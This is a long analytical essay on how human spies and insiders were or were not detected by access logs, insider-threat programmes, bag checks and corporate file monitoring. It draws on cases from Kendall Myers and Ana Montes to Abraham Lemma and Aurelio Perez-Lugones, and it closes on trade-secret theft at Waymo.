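Kendall Myers visited Cuba in December 1978, and a Cuban official recruited him the next year, while he was living in South Dakota. He returned to Washington to teach at the State Department's training institute and later became a senior analyst on Europe in the department's intelligence bureau. He retired in October 2007. An FBI agent posing as a Cuban officer approached him in April 2009, and the FBI arrested him and his wife that June. A judge sentenced him to life in prison.

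Prosecutors said that Myers's work computer showed him viewing more than 200 intelligence reports on Cuba between August 2006 and his retirement. Cuba was not his subject, so a reviewer who compared his reading with his job could have asked why. It is unclear whether anyone did so at the time. Officials have never explained publicly how the FBI came to suspect him, but some press reports after the arrest described an investigation of about three years. If that is right, the FBI may already have been watching Myers and checking his computer records when he opened many of those reports.

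It is even less clear what monitoring could have done in Manuel Rocha's case. He joined the State Department in 1981 and, according to the government, was already loyal to Cuba. He worked on Latin America at the White House, served as ambassador to Bolivia, and left the department in 2002. From 2006 to 2012 he advised the US military command responsible for the region. The FBI received information about him sometime before November 2022, when an undercover agent first contacted him. It arrested him in December 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison the following April.

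No public document describes what Rocha's logs contained. They would probably not have helped much, because a diplomat of his rank in Latin America had good reason to read about Cuba. A spy in such a post also does damage through his advice, which no log records as a betrayal. According to press reports, a Cuban defector identified Rocha as a spy in 2006, but American officials did not believe the defector. Rocha kept his advisory role for another six years.

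### Alexander Ma and Jerry Lee

Alexander Ma worked for the CIA from 1982 to 1989. In March 2001 he and an older relative, also a former CIA officer, met at least five Chinese intelligence officers in a Hong Kong hotel. Over three days the two described CIA operations, staff, sources and secret communications, and the officers paid them $50,000. In August 2004 Ma started work as a translator at the FBI's Honolulu office.

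*Affidavit of FBI Special Agent Chris Jensen* (Jensen, 2020) lists what Ma did at the FBI. In his first month he burned images of documents on missile technology onto a disc. On eight days between July and October 2005 he brought a camera into the secure workspace and photographed papers. He photocopied others, and in November 2010 he plugged a storage device into his FBI computer three times. Someone who read only the affidavit would think the FBI had missed all of this for years.

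When Ma pleaded guilty in May 2024, the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI had known of his Chinese contacts before it hired him, and had given him the job so that it could watch him. Some details in the affidavit fit that account. It gives dates for two calls Ma made to his handlers, one with a prepaid card in April 2003 to tell them how his application was going, and another on the day before he started work, when he said that he would be working for "the other side".

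Ma therefore went undetected for at most about three and a half years, from the Hong Kong meetings to his hiring, and he had no government computer in that time. He had left the CIA 12 years before the meetings and was giving away what he remembered, so no log could have recorded it. We can learn almost nothing about audit trails from his case. In 2019, an undercover FBI agent used a video of one of the 2001 meetings to convince Ma that he came from Chinese intelligence. This suggests that the video came from the Chinese side, which would be another resemblance to Hanssen's case, but Jensen does not explain how or when the FBI obtained it.

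Jerry Chun Shing Lee had also left the CIA, in 2007, before Chinese officers approached him in April 2010. The next month he typed answers to some of their questions, including where the CIA would assign its officers. In August 2012 the FBI searched his hotel rooms in Hawaii and found notebooks in which he had handwritten the names of CIA staff and sources. The search followed heavy losses among the CIA's sources in China, although prosecutors never proved in court that Lee had caused them.

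The FBI interviewed Lee in 2013 and let him return to Hong Kong. It did not arrest him until January 2018, when he flew to New York, and he later received 19 years in prison. He had gone unsuspected for at most a little over two years, and nearly all the remaining time before his arrest came after the FBI had found the notebooks.

### Cases outside the United States

Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa in July 2007 and offered his services. He worked at an intelligence centre in Halifax, where he had access to a network that Canada shares with the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. He searched for material about Russia, copied it to a floppy disk, moved it to a memory stick and took it home. He then saved it as a draft in an e-mail account that his handlers could open. They paid him about $3,000 a month.

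Canadian police arrested Delisle in January 2012 after a warning from the FBI. By then he had been spying for four and a half years. Reading about foreign forces was his job, so his searches would have looked normal. But he also copied material from the secure network onto a floppy disk, and a rule against that, or an alert when someone did it, might have caught him in the first month.

In Sweden, a court found in January 2023 that Peyman Kia and his brother Payam had spied for the GRU from 2011 to 2021. Peyman obtained the documents through his jobs at the security service and military intelligence. He was sentenced to life in prison, and Payam to nearly ten years. Press reports say the search for a mole began around 2017. If so, the brothers spied for about six years before anyone suspected a mole, and about four more years passed before they were arrested. Much of the trial was closed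 to the public, so outsiders cannot tell what prompted the search or what part logs played in it. The most likely explanation for the slow detection is that Peyman's access looked like ordinary work, but this is tentative.

German authorities arrested Carsten L., an official at Germany's foreign intelligence service, in December 2022 and accused him of passing secrets to Russia through a courier that autumn. He did not last for years, but according to German press reports, the case began when an allied service discovered that the Russians had documents from his agency and passed on a warning. The agency had modern systems, and he allegedly took material that his position let him see.

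| Spy | Known active spying | Last known act or access to arrest | First alarm | Why the records did not expose him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanssen | About 9 years in three periods | None | Loss of FBI sources | No usable record to 1991, unread record from 1999 |
| Aragoncillo | About 5 years | Weeks at most | His contact with immigration officials | Unread record |
| Myers | About 28 years | 19 months | Not public | Unread record, for the last years |
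| Rocha | At least 21 years | Up to 21 years | Information from an undisclosed source | Access looked normal |
| Ma | 2001 to 2010 | Almost 10 years | Not public; the FBI knew by 2004 | No record of what he said in 2001 |
| Lee | 3½ years at most | About 4 years | Probably the loss of CIA sources | No record |
| Delisle | 4½ years | None | Warning from the FBI | Access looked normal |
| Kia brothers | 10 years | None | Not public | Access probably looked normal |
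| Carsten L. | A few months | Weeks | Warning from an allied service | Access looked normal |

Reviewers with time to read the logs would have had a good chance of catching Hanssen, Aragoncillo and perhaps Myers, who all searched for or read material well outside their jobs. For the others, either their access would have looked routine in the logs or no log covered what they took.

### Whether these careers began too early to count

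Most of these people had lost their access before modern monitoring existed. President Obama ordered US agencies to set up insider-threat programmes only in October 2011, after Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst, had given a huge number of documents to WikiLeaks. The rules on user activity monitoring came later. By then Myers and Lee had left government (both in 2007), Rocha had left the State Department (in 2002), and Hanssen was in prison. Someone who accepts premise 3 can fairly argue that their long careers show what happened without such monitoring, and that the same people would be caught today.

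This objection holds for most of the American cases. It is weaker for those where a record existed and nobody looked at it, because new software doesn't guarantee that anyone will read what it records. A presidential order also did not put the software on every network. The CIA network that Schulte stole from in 2016 still had none.

The objection clearly does not apply to Carsten L., and it may apply only in part to the later years of the Kia case. It also does not apply to two cases that reached sentencing in 2025. In September a court in Dresden convicted Jian G., a former aide to a German member of the European Parliament, of spying for China. He held the job from 2019 to 2024 and used it to collect more than 500 documents, some of which the Parliament rated as especially sensitive. He worked on a modern network for over four years, although a parliament does not watch its staff the way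 an intelligence agency does.

Korbein Schultz, a US Army intelligence analyst, began selling documents to a contact who appeared to be in China in June 2022, soon after receiving his top secret clearance. He sent at least 92 documents before his arrest 21 months later, in March 2024. A judge sentenced him to seven years in prison in April 2025.

Twenty-one months is short compared with how long Hanssen or Myers spied, but right truncation makes any comparison unreliable. The Army has not said publicly what exposed him. If its monitoring detected his downloads, his case supports premise 3. If the FBI found him by watching his contact, the Army's logs served only as evidence, and he could have continued for much longer with a more careful buyer.

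## When government monitoring itself raised the alarm

Premise 2 needs cases that began with a proactive alert, and it is unclear whether Korbein Schultz's did. The US government is a good place to look for such cases because it has required its agencies to monitor their classified networks for more than a decade.

### How an alert reaches an analyst

President Obama's order of October 2011, Executive Order 13587, told every agency with classified networks to name a senior official for insider threats and to assess its own progress. It also created the National Insider Threat Task Force, which the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence lead jointly. In November 2012 the White House issued minimum standards for these programmes. Each agency must:

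- bring security, counterintelligence, personnel and computer records together so that analysts can compare them
- monitor what users do on classified networks
- train new staff to recognise and report warning signs within 30 days of joining, and everyone once a year

The standards left the technical details open. A 2014 directive, CNSSD 504, added them, including the capture of keystrokes and screen images. In 2016 the Pentagon ordered contractors that handle classified information to set up their own insider-threat programmes.

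If Ruth Calder's agency met all these rules, her print job might be handled like this:

1. Software on her workstation records the session and sends it to a central server.
2. The server compares the session with rules that the agency has written. One rule might flag anyone who pastes text from a secret report into an unmarked document and prints it.
3. The alert joins a queue at the agency's insider-threat office. An analyst replays the images of her screen and checks whether the report falls within her field.
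4. If something looks wrong, the analyst asks for her travel, badge and personnel records, and security officials and lawyers decide whether to open an inquiry.
5. If they find signs that secrets have gone to a foreign power, a 1994 law obliges the agency to tell the FBI immediately.

Calder could then be detected within a day or two. But the analyst would probably close the alert if he learned at the third step that fuel storage was her subject. Each agency writes its own rules and decides how many analysts to hire, so two agencies can both meet the standards and notice very different things. False alarms also limit how sensitive the rules can be.

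Continuous vetting adds records from outside the workplace. The government used to reinvestigate people with top secret clearances about every five years and those with secret clearances every ten. It now checks their names automatically, year-round, against criminal, terrorism, credit, other financial, foreign travel and public records. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs the checks for the Pentagon, said in October 2021 that it had enrolled all of the roughly 3.6 million people with Defense Department clearances.

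These checks could expose someone like Aldrich Ames, who paid cash for a house he couldn't afford. They would be less useful against Reality Winner, who took no money, and they can't show which documents someone has passed on.

### What the auditors found

Several audits show that practice lagged well behind the rules. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Defense Department and six of its components. All had begun to implement the minimum standards, but they had not consistently adopted other elements GAO considered important, such as a baseline of normal user behaviour for identifying unusual activity.

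In 2017, 16 years after Robert Hanssen's arrest, the Justice Department's Inspector General reviewed the FBI's insider-threat programme. The FBI had no complete inventory of its classified systems, so it couldn't be sure that its monitoring covered all of them. The Inspector General also wanted the FBI to handle leads from the programme more systematically.

In 2022 the Pentagon's Inspector General found that the insider-threat offices of Defense Department components did not consistently report incidents to the central unit that is supposed to combine their reports. Two offices could therefore each have had a mild concern about the same person without anyone connecting the two.

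GAO's May 2023 audit of the Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, was harsher. The department had set up its programme in 2014 but still had not implemented seven required measures, although independent reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations. After Teixeira's arrest, the Pentagon reviewed its own security. In July 2023 it announced that a new office would oversee user activity monitoring and improve threat monitoring across all its networks, which suggests that coverage had been patchy until then.

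Continuous vetting has also been delayed. The Pentagon had planned to finish the computer system for its vetting work in 2019, but GAO reported in 2023 that the programme still lacked a reliable schedule.

None of these audits measured how often monitoring catches an insider first. But they show that failures to catch a spy since 2011 are not always a fair test of the software.

### Abraham Lemma and the 60-day review

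Abraham Lemma worked on the computer help desk of the State Department's intelligence bureau from at least 2021. According to FedScoop's *Department of State IT contractor arrested on espionage charges*, the FBI alleged that he searched classified portals for intelligence reports he had no work reason to read. He copied information from at least 85 of them, mostly about Ethiopia, and sent secrets to a contact there through an encrypted messaging app. Ethiopia's government was at war with forces from its Tigray region until late 2022.

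After Lemma's arrest, the State Department announced that it had found signs of the theft during a 60-day internal security review, begun in response to Teixeira's arrest. No public account mentions an earlier tip from an ally, a defector or a newspaper. Ethiopia had every reason to keep the theft secret, so this was covert espionage, and the department seems to have discovered it through its own review. Lemma's case therefore supports premises 2 and 3 better than Winner's or Teixeira's does.

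It is unclear what the reviewers looked at. They probably searched the access logs, where a help-desk technician who opens dozens of reports on Ethiopia should stand out. But a colleague could also have alerted them during the review, which would be consistent with the department's statement.

The dates make the monitoring look less impressive. The criminal complaint against Lemma covers 19 December 2022 to 7 August 2023, according to HSToday's reprint of the official announcement. The FBI arrested him on 24 August, about eight months after the start of that period, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested on Espionage Charges*.

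Lemma pleaded guilty on 3 November 2026, and prosecutors then put the start of the conspiracy in 2021. Mereja Media's *Former US contractor admits passing secrets to Ethiopian officials during Ethiopia's war* quotes a message he sent to an Ethiopian contact on 18 December 2021: "We have to finish these people once and for all". He sent more information later that day and asked for drones. Counting from that message, the conspiracy began at least 614 days, or 20 months, before his arrest. The 2023 complaint alone would have given only 40% of that time.

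The first 481 of those days came before Teixeira's arrest. Routine monitoring is not known to have flagged Lemma in that time, and his employer apparently found him only because an unrelated leak had led it to search its records. His case shows that a determined search of stored records can find a spy nobody suspected, but it is weaker evidence that everyday alerts do.

Software could have caught other signs. Mereja Media reports that someone using an Ethiopian internet address accessed a government system linked to Lemma's work 31 times between 13 April and 21 June 2023, sometimes when he was not in Ethiopia. The system was presumably unclassified, because classified networks are not normally reachable from the public internet. The minimum standards require user activity monitoring only on classified networks. Even so, a rule that flags log-ins from a country where the user is not present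 is one of the simplest an agency could write.

The FBI also listed more than $55,000 in deposits to one of Lemma's bank accounts between January 2022 and July 2023. Some of the cash deposits coincided with his trips to Ethiopia and with times when he had copied reports. Continuous vetting is meant to detect unexplained money and foreign travel, but nobody has publicly credited it with raising the alarm.

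The delay was harmful. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. contractor admits passing U.S. top-secret information to Ethiopia in its war* (2026) reports that, according to an FBI official, Lemma had admitted that Ethiopian officials used his intelligence in military operations. If the judge accepts his plea agreement, he will be sentenced to between 10 years and 21 years and 10 months in prison. Sentencing is due on 14 April 2027.

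### Mariam Thompson's six weeks

Mariam Thompson, a contract linguist at a US special operations base in Erbil, Iraq, may be a better example of a routine alert. Prosecutors said in March 2020 that audit logs showed a "notable shift" in her activity from 30 December 2019, a day after US air strikes on Iranian-backed forces in Iraq. Over the next six weeks she opened dozens of files on human sources, including their names and photographs, without needing them for her work. The FBI arrested her on 27 February, 59 days after the shift. She had been passing secrets to a man with ties to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. In 2021 a judge sentenced her to 23 years in prison.

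Monitoring software should notice a sudden change in what one person reads, and the speed of the arrest is consistent with an alert. The recipient was covert too. But prosecutors did not say whether the log entries started the investigation or whether investigators found them after a tip, and surveillance of her contact could also have led to her. By the time she was arrested, she had given away the identities of at least eight human sources.

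### What came first in the Tellis case

On 11 October 2025, the FBI searched the home of Ashley Tellis, the State Department adviser who allegedly printed a classified file under a false name. Prosecutors later claimed he had "tens of thousands of pages of classified material", according to IANS's *Indian-American expert Ashley Tellis espionage case dismissed by US judge*.

What drew attention to Tellis is not public. According to press accounts of the FBI's affidavit, the earliest computer activity it described was in September 2025, about a month before the search. But it also described a September 2022 dinner with Chinese officials at a Virginia restaurant. Tellis allegedly arrived with an envelope and did not appear to have it when he left, which sounds like something someone observed at the time.

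The FBI may therefore have come across Tellis three years earlier while watching the Chinese officials, and looked at his printing only later. Or agents could have received an alert about his printing first, then gone back to old surveillance notes and found his name.

A grand jury indicted Ashley Tellis in February 2026 on 11 counts of keeping documents dated between 2018 and 2025, according to IANS's *Ashley Tellis indicted on 11 Espionage counts in US Court*. He was not charged with passing anything to anyone. He may have taken documents home throughout those seven years, or he may have taken the older ones long after they were written. If he took them throughout, he had gone undetected for years by the time of his printing in September 2025.

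Prosecutors had charged Tellis under a provision for people in "unauthorised possession" of secrets. His lawyers argued that it could not apply because the government had entrusted him with the documents, and on 16 April 2026 a judge granted their motion to dismiss the case. The dismissal had nothing to do with logs, and it was "without prejudice", so prosecutors can charge him again.

### Aurelio Perez-Lugones and the retrieved print job

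Aurelio Perez-Lugones served in the US Navy until 2002 and then became a government contractor. In 2025 he maintained classified computer systems at a site in Annapolis Junction, Maryland. That September he passed two online courses, one on handling classified information and one on unauthorised disclosure.

Prosecutors say a pattern began when he allegedly pasted the top secret report into a Word document and printed it on 28 October. Johnson, the FBI agent who applied to search a reporter's home in the case, matches five reports with five articles in the *Washington Post*.

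| Report | Classification | What he allegedly did | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Top secret | Printed it on 28 October 2025 | 31 October |
| Second | Secret | Printed a summary on 5 November | 11 November |
| Third | Confidential | Printed it on 4 December | 8 December |
| Fourth | Secret | Viewed it on 5 January 2026 | 6 January |
| Fifth | Secret | Accessed it on 8 January and took a copy | 9 January |

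According to the complaint attached to Johnson's affidavit, the print system recorded the first job under the name "Microsoft Word - Document1". Perez-Lugones's employer retrieved a copy of the pages, which preserved the badly cropped screenshot.

One bullet point was illegible in the screenshot and missing from the *Post*'s article, but this is only modest evidence that Perez-Lugones was the source. A reporter with a complete copy who dropped one of the four bullet points at random would have had a one in four chance of dropping the illegible one. The match therefore makes Perez-Lugones at most four times as likely to be the source as someone with a complete copy. The five close matches in time are much stronger evidence.

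The public record does not establish whether an alert or the first article came first. His employer may have received a warning about the print job on 28 October, but the later events fit a retrospective audit better. He printed more reports on 5 November and 4 December, apparently without anyone stopping him. The earliest dated investigative step is the FBI's physical surveillance, which began on 12 December, six weeks after the first article and four days after the third. If there was an alert in October, either nobody acted on it quickly or the FBI let him continue to gather evidence against him.

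The order of events hardly affects how quickly this case was detected, because the *Post* quoted the report within three days and an alert could have shortened the undetected period by at most that much.

From 12 December, agents followed Perez-Lugones every day from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., and five days later they began monitoring his home by camera around the clock. They never saw him meet the reporter. By January he was taking notes on a yellow pad, which would leave nothing in the print log. On 7 January, observers saw him look back and forth between his screen and the pad, then leave his workplace with a page.

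Agents stopped him outside his home on 8 January, 72 days after the first print job. He agreed to unlock his phone, where they found messages to the reporter set to delete after one day. He had sent her a classified document and written that he was "going quiet for a bit" to see whether anyone asked questions, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention of Classified National Defense*. He apparently did not know that the FBI was following him.

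Perez-Lugones has pleaded not guilty. By May 2026 a judge had ordered his release until trial after finding little risk that he would leak more secrets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Second judge maintains DOJ can't search data seized from Post reporter* (2026). A second judge had also refused to let the Justice Department search the devices the FBI took from the reporter, leaving that search to the court.

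### Known alerts and secret ones

No public record of these cases describes a routine alert that came before every other sign of betrayal. Five cases come close enough to be possible examples, counting that of Gregory Justice, a satellite engineer whose employer recorded him copying files before the FBI's sting.

| Person | Evidence that monitoring came first | Other possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
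| Gregory Justice | Software recorded a memory stick three months before the sting | His earlier call to the Russian embassy |
| Mariam Thompson | Logs showed a sudden change in her reading | Surveillance of her contact |
| Abraham Lemma | The State Department credits its own review | A tip during the review |
| Ashley Tellis | Printing records from the month before the search | Surveillance of Chinese officials |
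| Aurelio Perez-Lugones | His employer retrieved his print job | The *Post*'s first article |

Lemma is the only one whose employer has publicly claimed to have found him first, and it found him in a special review. The Justice Department says Asif Rahman repeatedly printed classified documents from spring 2024 into November, which means he continued for weeks after two of them had appeared online. However, no alert about his earlier printing is publicly known.

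Successful alerts may be missing from the public record because an agency that notices an employee's misconduct on the first day can take away his clearance and dismiss him without going to court. The DIA let Kevin Mallory go in 2011, partly for sharing details of a secret proposal, and the public learned of it only because he later spied for China. Even in a prosecution, the government has good reason to hide which rule produced the alert, since the next insider could use that knowledge to avoid triggering it.

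The lack of disclosed alerts proves less if prosecutors rarely disclose them. Suppose alerts had started ten prosecutions, and prosecutors had a one-in-five chance of disclosing each alert. The chance that they would disclose none of the ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so ten undisclosed successes would not be very surprising. If prosecutors disclosed alerts half the time, the chance would fall to about 0.1%.

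Agencies do have some reason to publicise their successes. They need to justify the cost of monitoring to Congress, and a known success might deter other insiders. The State Department disclosed its review on the day prosecutors unsealed the charges against Lemma. Without naming anyone or revealing a detection rule, agencies could publish how many FBI referrals began with an alert, but no such figure appears to be public.

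## Information taken without a trace in system logs

Monitoring software can only raise an alert about something a computer records. Suppose Ruth Calder reads *Harbour Survey 14* at her desk without printing it, then types out what she remembers at home that evening. The access log has one entry, for opening the report, and nothing shows that any of its contents left the building.

An access log shows that someone viewed a document, while a print log or a list of files copied to a memory stick shows that a copy left the system. A person who photographs a screen, takes notes by hand or memorises a passage appears only in the access log. A person who hears a secret in a meeting may not appear in any of these records.

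The missing record also slows the search for the source. After Reality Winner leaked a printed report, the NSA could set aside everyone who had read it without printing it. If Calder passes on a report from memory, her agency has to consider everyone who read it. The agency may not even know which report to look up, because the foreign service receives a paraphrase that could have come from several documents.

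### Ana Montes at the Defense Intelligence Agency

Ana Montes spied for Cuba for more than 16 years, most of them as an analyst at the DIA. She was a paralegal at the Justice Department when she agreed, at a dinner in New York in December 1984, to help the Cubans. She joined the DIA the next September, and the FBI arrested her at DIA headquarters on 21 September 2001. The fullest official account is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). Its staff reviewed more than 250,000 pages of documents and interviewed 78 current and former officials, as well as Montes.

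Montes decided early on never to take classified material out of the office. She memorised what she read, then told her Cuban handlers about it or wrote it down. CBS News' *Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba* describes her typing up pages of secrets at night.

Guards at DIA buildings searched bags at random, which convinced her that carrying papers out would be unwise. The DIA also warned staff that it could monitor their computers at any time, so she searched only for subjects that she could explain as part of her job, and she told the Cubans that she would not look for anything else.

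Her job gave her plenty to memorize. She covered El Salvador, then Nicaragua and, from February 1993, Cuba. Some Pentagon officials called her "Ms. Cuba". From about January 1986 to late 1998 she met her handlers in the Washington area every two or three weeks, or between 220 and 340 times. A reviewer who read every entry in her access logs from her last eight years would have seen an analyst reading about the country she was assigned to cover.

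The review found no evidence that Montes ever carried classified documents out, but documents that got past the guards would have left none. Much of the rest of its account comes from her own debriefings. Her plea agreement required her to tell the truth and take polygraph tests, but she had lied to the DIA before, about her degree and other matters. She also insisted that Cuba had no part in her applying to the DIA, although her own lawyer had told prosecutors that the Cubans steered her there and helped with the application.

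She did photograph one set of official papers and pass it to the Cubans. It contained the DIA's reports of its investigations into her, which she got by requesting her own security file in 1992 under the Privacy Act, which lets people see government records about themselves.

### How investigators reached her

A colleague suspected Montes more than five years before her arrest. On 24 February 1996 Cuban fighters shot down two light aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group. The day before, Montes had arranged for US officials to meet members of a think tank who had recently visited Cuba. After the shooting, a think tank representative told the press that the United States shared the blame. The colleague believed that Cuban intelligence had orchestrated these events to influence American opinion, and that Montes was involved.

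He reported his concerns in April 1996. A DIA agent interviewed Montes in November, and others who knew about the meeting supported her account. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, the agent could not substantiate the allegation. Montes passed a routine security review the following March and kept her clearance.

The colleague was right that Montes was working for Cuba, but he based this on her politics and behaviour and had no evidence that she had passed on secrets. If she searched only for things her job required, the DIA's computer records could hardly have provided that evidence.

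By 1998 the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent somewhere in US intelligence. How the FBI learned of the agent is blacked out in the published review. Investigators first thought the agent probably worked for the CIA. One of their main leads was a trip the suspect had made to the US naval base at Guantanamo Bay in Cuba, but the search for travel records produced nothing useful. The Air Force command that held passenger records routinely destroyed them after six months.

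In September 2000, agents in the DIA's counterintelligence office began focusing on Montes because she matched the profile of the unknown spy. They first tried to convince the FBI through personal contacts. On 13 October they presented their case at a meeting, and the FBI took it up. The review suggests that a formal written referral might have brought the FBI in sooner.

| Stage of the Montes case | Dates | Length |
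|---|---|---|
| Undetected period | December 1984 to 1998 at the latest | about 13 years |
| Attribution time | 1998 to October 2000 | about 2 years |
| Gathering evidence | October 2000 to September 2001 | 11 months |

If the colleague's report counts as the first suspicion, the undetected period falls to a little over 11 years.

On the day of her arrest, FBI agents told Montes that a senior Cuban intelligence official had given them information implicating her. If so, her case began much like Robert Hanssen's, with a source on the other side. But investigators sometimes bluff in interviews, so the statement is weak evidence on its own. A Pentagon counterintelligence official told the review's staff that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky".

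Montes left no known record of taking information out of the DIA, but she did leave a record of sending it to Cuba. The evidence for a trial came largely from her home. The Miami Herald quotes the criminal complaint, which describes a message that investigators partly recovered from her laptop's hard drive. The message contained details of a special access program, a secret project that only people on a restricted list may know about. Spyscape's *Ana Montes* includes a quotation describing her ciphers and the remnants on the laptop as the only unimpeachable evidence for a court.

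### Recent insiders who took notes

Three more recent insiders are known or alleged to have copied secrets by hand, and all three were seen or filmed doing it. In two of the cases, something else had already prompted an investigation, and the sighting added evidence. Office cameras filmed Nathan Laatsch writing, but the FBI was already investigating him because the country he had approached had reported his offer. The FBI had begun following Aurelio Perez-Lugones almost four weeks before observers saw him look back and forth between his screen and a notepad.

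Of the three cases, Jack Teixeira's sticky note is the only one that someone noticed before any known suspicion of a leak. His unit told him to shred it, and he went on leaking for about seven months. A witness can make up for a missing log entry, but only if security staff hear about the note and check what it says.

Insiders may rarely rely on handwritten notes or memory. Herbig finds that American spies have "moved with the times" and use whatever technology they can get. However, her data cover only people who were discovered, and those who leave fewer records are probably harder to find. Suppose that half of all insiders copy files and half rely on notes and memory. If investigators find 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, the second group will make up only one in five known cases.

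### What phone bans and bag checks can do

Secure workplaces commonly ban phones and cameras, which removes the quickest way to copy a screen. A colleague who sees a phone in the room also knows it should not be there, whereas a pen does not stand out because almost everyone has one. But someone still has to notice the device, and a ban cannot stop people from memorising what they read.

Random bag checks are a better deterrent to a long-serving spy who carries papers out repeatedly than to someone who plans a single theft, because each trip adds another chance of being caught. If guards search one person in 50 and always find hidden papers, someone who takes papers once has a 2% chance of being caught. Someone who does it 250 times, roughly once for each of Montes's meetings, has a 99% chance (1 − 0.98^250). If a search finds hidden papers only one time in ten, the chance of being caught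 over 250 trips drops to 39%.

The results of bag checks vary. Montes's account is direct evidence that they can change a spy's methods, although she kept spying. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, took classified material home for about two decades, and ClearanceJobs reports that it included paper documents and discs as well as digital files. In a 2006 case described by Fox News (2015), a former employee of a subcontractor at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory had about 200 pages of documents and a portable storage drive at home. Her lawyer said she had taken the material to catch up on work and had shown it to nobody.

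In 2003, staff at the US National Archives quickly noticed that documents were missing after a visit by Sandy Berger, a former national security adviser. An official telephoned him about them two days after the visit. According to Fox News, an inspector general's report said that Berger had already cut up three of the four documents he took. The staff had made copies of some documents and could tell that others were gone. Counting papers can expose someone who takes an original, but it doesn't detect copying or memorising, because the original stays in place.

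These cases do not show how often such controls succeed. The Inspector General's review covers only one spy, and court records do not include people deterred by a bag check.

### Limiting and checking what people read

Access limits work against every method of removal, including memorisation, because nobody can take information from a document they never see. In her first job, at the Justice Department, for example, Montes could read only the documents her duties required, most of them historical, and she realised that she would need another job to be of real use to the Cubans. Limits helped much less at the DIA, where her duties came to include the subject Cuba cared about most.

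Access limits can also help investigators by shortening the list of suspects. The Pentagon made poor use of this advantage in the late 1990s, when it had no central register of the people cleared for special access programs. The Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered a plan for one in August 1999, but officials did not expect the finished system until early 2007. In the meantime, investigators who learned that Cuba knew about several of these programs could not search a single database for the people cleared for all of them.

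Comparing what people open with what their jobs require would have been unlikely to flag Montes, who deliberately stayed within her field. But her fear of monitoring seems to have limited what she gave away. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General says that the DIA's warnings may have deterred her from downloading documents, and they also kept her from browsing. Hanssen, whose logs nobody reviewed, searched far more widely. Their accounts agree that monitoring narrows what a careful spy will look for, but both spies described their motives after being caught, and two cases are too few to measure the effect.

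A polygraph test depends less on records, because the examiner asks whether the person has passed on secrets by any method. Montes passed one while she was spying, but the review cites four other spies who feared the test and would not have applied for jobs that required it. In 1985 Montes knew that the DIA, unlike the CIA and the NSA, did not test applicants.

### The price of working slowly

These methods matter little for satellite drawings, source code and large databases, which nobody could reproduce from memory in useful detail. An insider who copies files can take more in a few minutes than Montes could remember in a year, so monitoring that forces spies to rely on memory probably prevents most of the harm in these cases.

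The need to memorise information limits a spy much less when a secret fits into a sentence. CBS News reports that Montes revealed the identities of undercover American intelligence officers, and a name takes seconds to memorise. Small amounts also add up over a long career. A spy who typed two pages after work on 230 days a year would produce 7,360 pages in 16 years.

Relying on memory has other disadvantages for the spy. A typed recollection has no official markings, so the recipient has to trust the person who wrote it. Montes had years to earn that trust, but a stranger who offers secrets usually has to send some proof. Laatsch and Jonathan Toebbe both did, and in each case the recipient went to the American authorities. Memorizing is also slow, so the spy has to stay in contact with the foreign service for longer. Someone could have seen Montes with a Cuban officer at any of their meetings,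 and her messages eventually provided evidence against her. Even so, she met her handlers regularly for about 13 years before the FBI identified her.

The timing of Montes's arrest shows that even a small amount of information can matter. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the DIA assigned her to a team assessing the effects of American bombing in Afghanistan. The FBI wanted to keep watching her in case she led it to other Cuban agents. But the DIA's director insisted on acting before the bombing began, because her new post would have given her access to information about the war.

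## Trade-secret theft at Waymo, Apple and Google

Ana Montes could memorise what she gave away, but an engineer who leaves for a rival usually wants drawings, source code or specifications, and has to copy files. Monitoring should therefore work better against company thieves than against a spy like her. Companies also describe their monitoring in more detail than agencies do. They have a legal reason to, because US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, so their legal complaints are likely to show their monitoring at its best.

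### How companies watch their files

Data-loss monitoring usually relies on an endpoint agent, a program that the company installs on every work laptop to record file transfers. Because the agent runs on the laptop, it can read a file before the browser encrypts it.

Uploads to cloud storage are harder to judge because an employee's work and private accounts may be with the same provider. The tool has to identify which account is receiving the file. It can then check whether the employee is sending more than usual.

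According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2025), Google kept employees' badge times, login records and IP addresses in one database, which software and analysts checked regularly. If an employee's badge opened a door in California while their account connected from another country, the security team would receive an "Impossible Location Signal".

Government monitoring of classified networks can collect more than this, including keystrokes. But one company usually owns the laptops, file servers, doors and personnel files, so its staff can compare the records from all of them in an afternoon. A company can also cut off a suspect's access within the hour, without first determining whether that would harm a prosecution. A company's main disadvantage is that its laptops are connected to the internet, which gives a thief many more ways to get files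 out.

Companies have another advantage when a thief resigns, because they know whom to examine and roughly which weeks to check. Many collect the person's devices, hold an exit interview and review recent downloads. To see how much this helps, suppose 1,000 of a company's 10,000 engineers leave in a year, and 30 of them take files, as do 10 of the 9,000 who stay. Suppose also that the monitoring software flags 90% of the thieves and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

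| | Thieves flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers who leave | 27 | about 10 | 73% |
| Engineers who stay | 9 | about 90 | 9% |

The software is equally accurate for both groups. Its alerts about leavers are worth far more because theft is much more common among them.

### Waymo and the misdirected e-mail

Anthony Levandowski ran the Google team that developed lidar, the laser sensors a self-driving car uses to measure its surroundings. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Anthony Scott Levandowski* (2019) alleged that he downloaded about 14,000 files from the project's design server on 11 December 2015 and moved them to his own laptop three days later. He resigned without notice on 27 January 2016. Uber bought his new company, Otto, that August.

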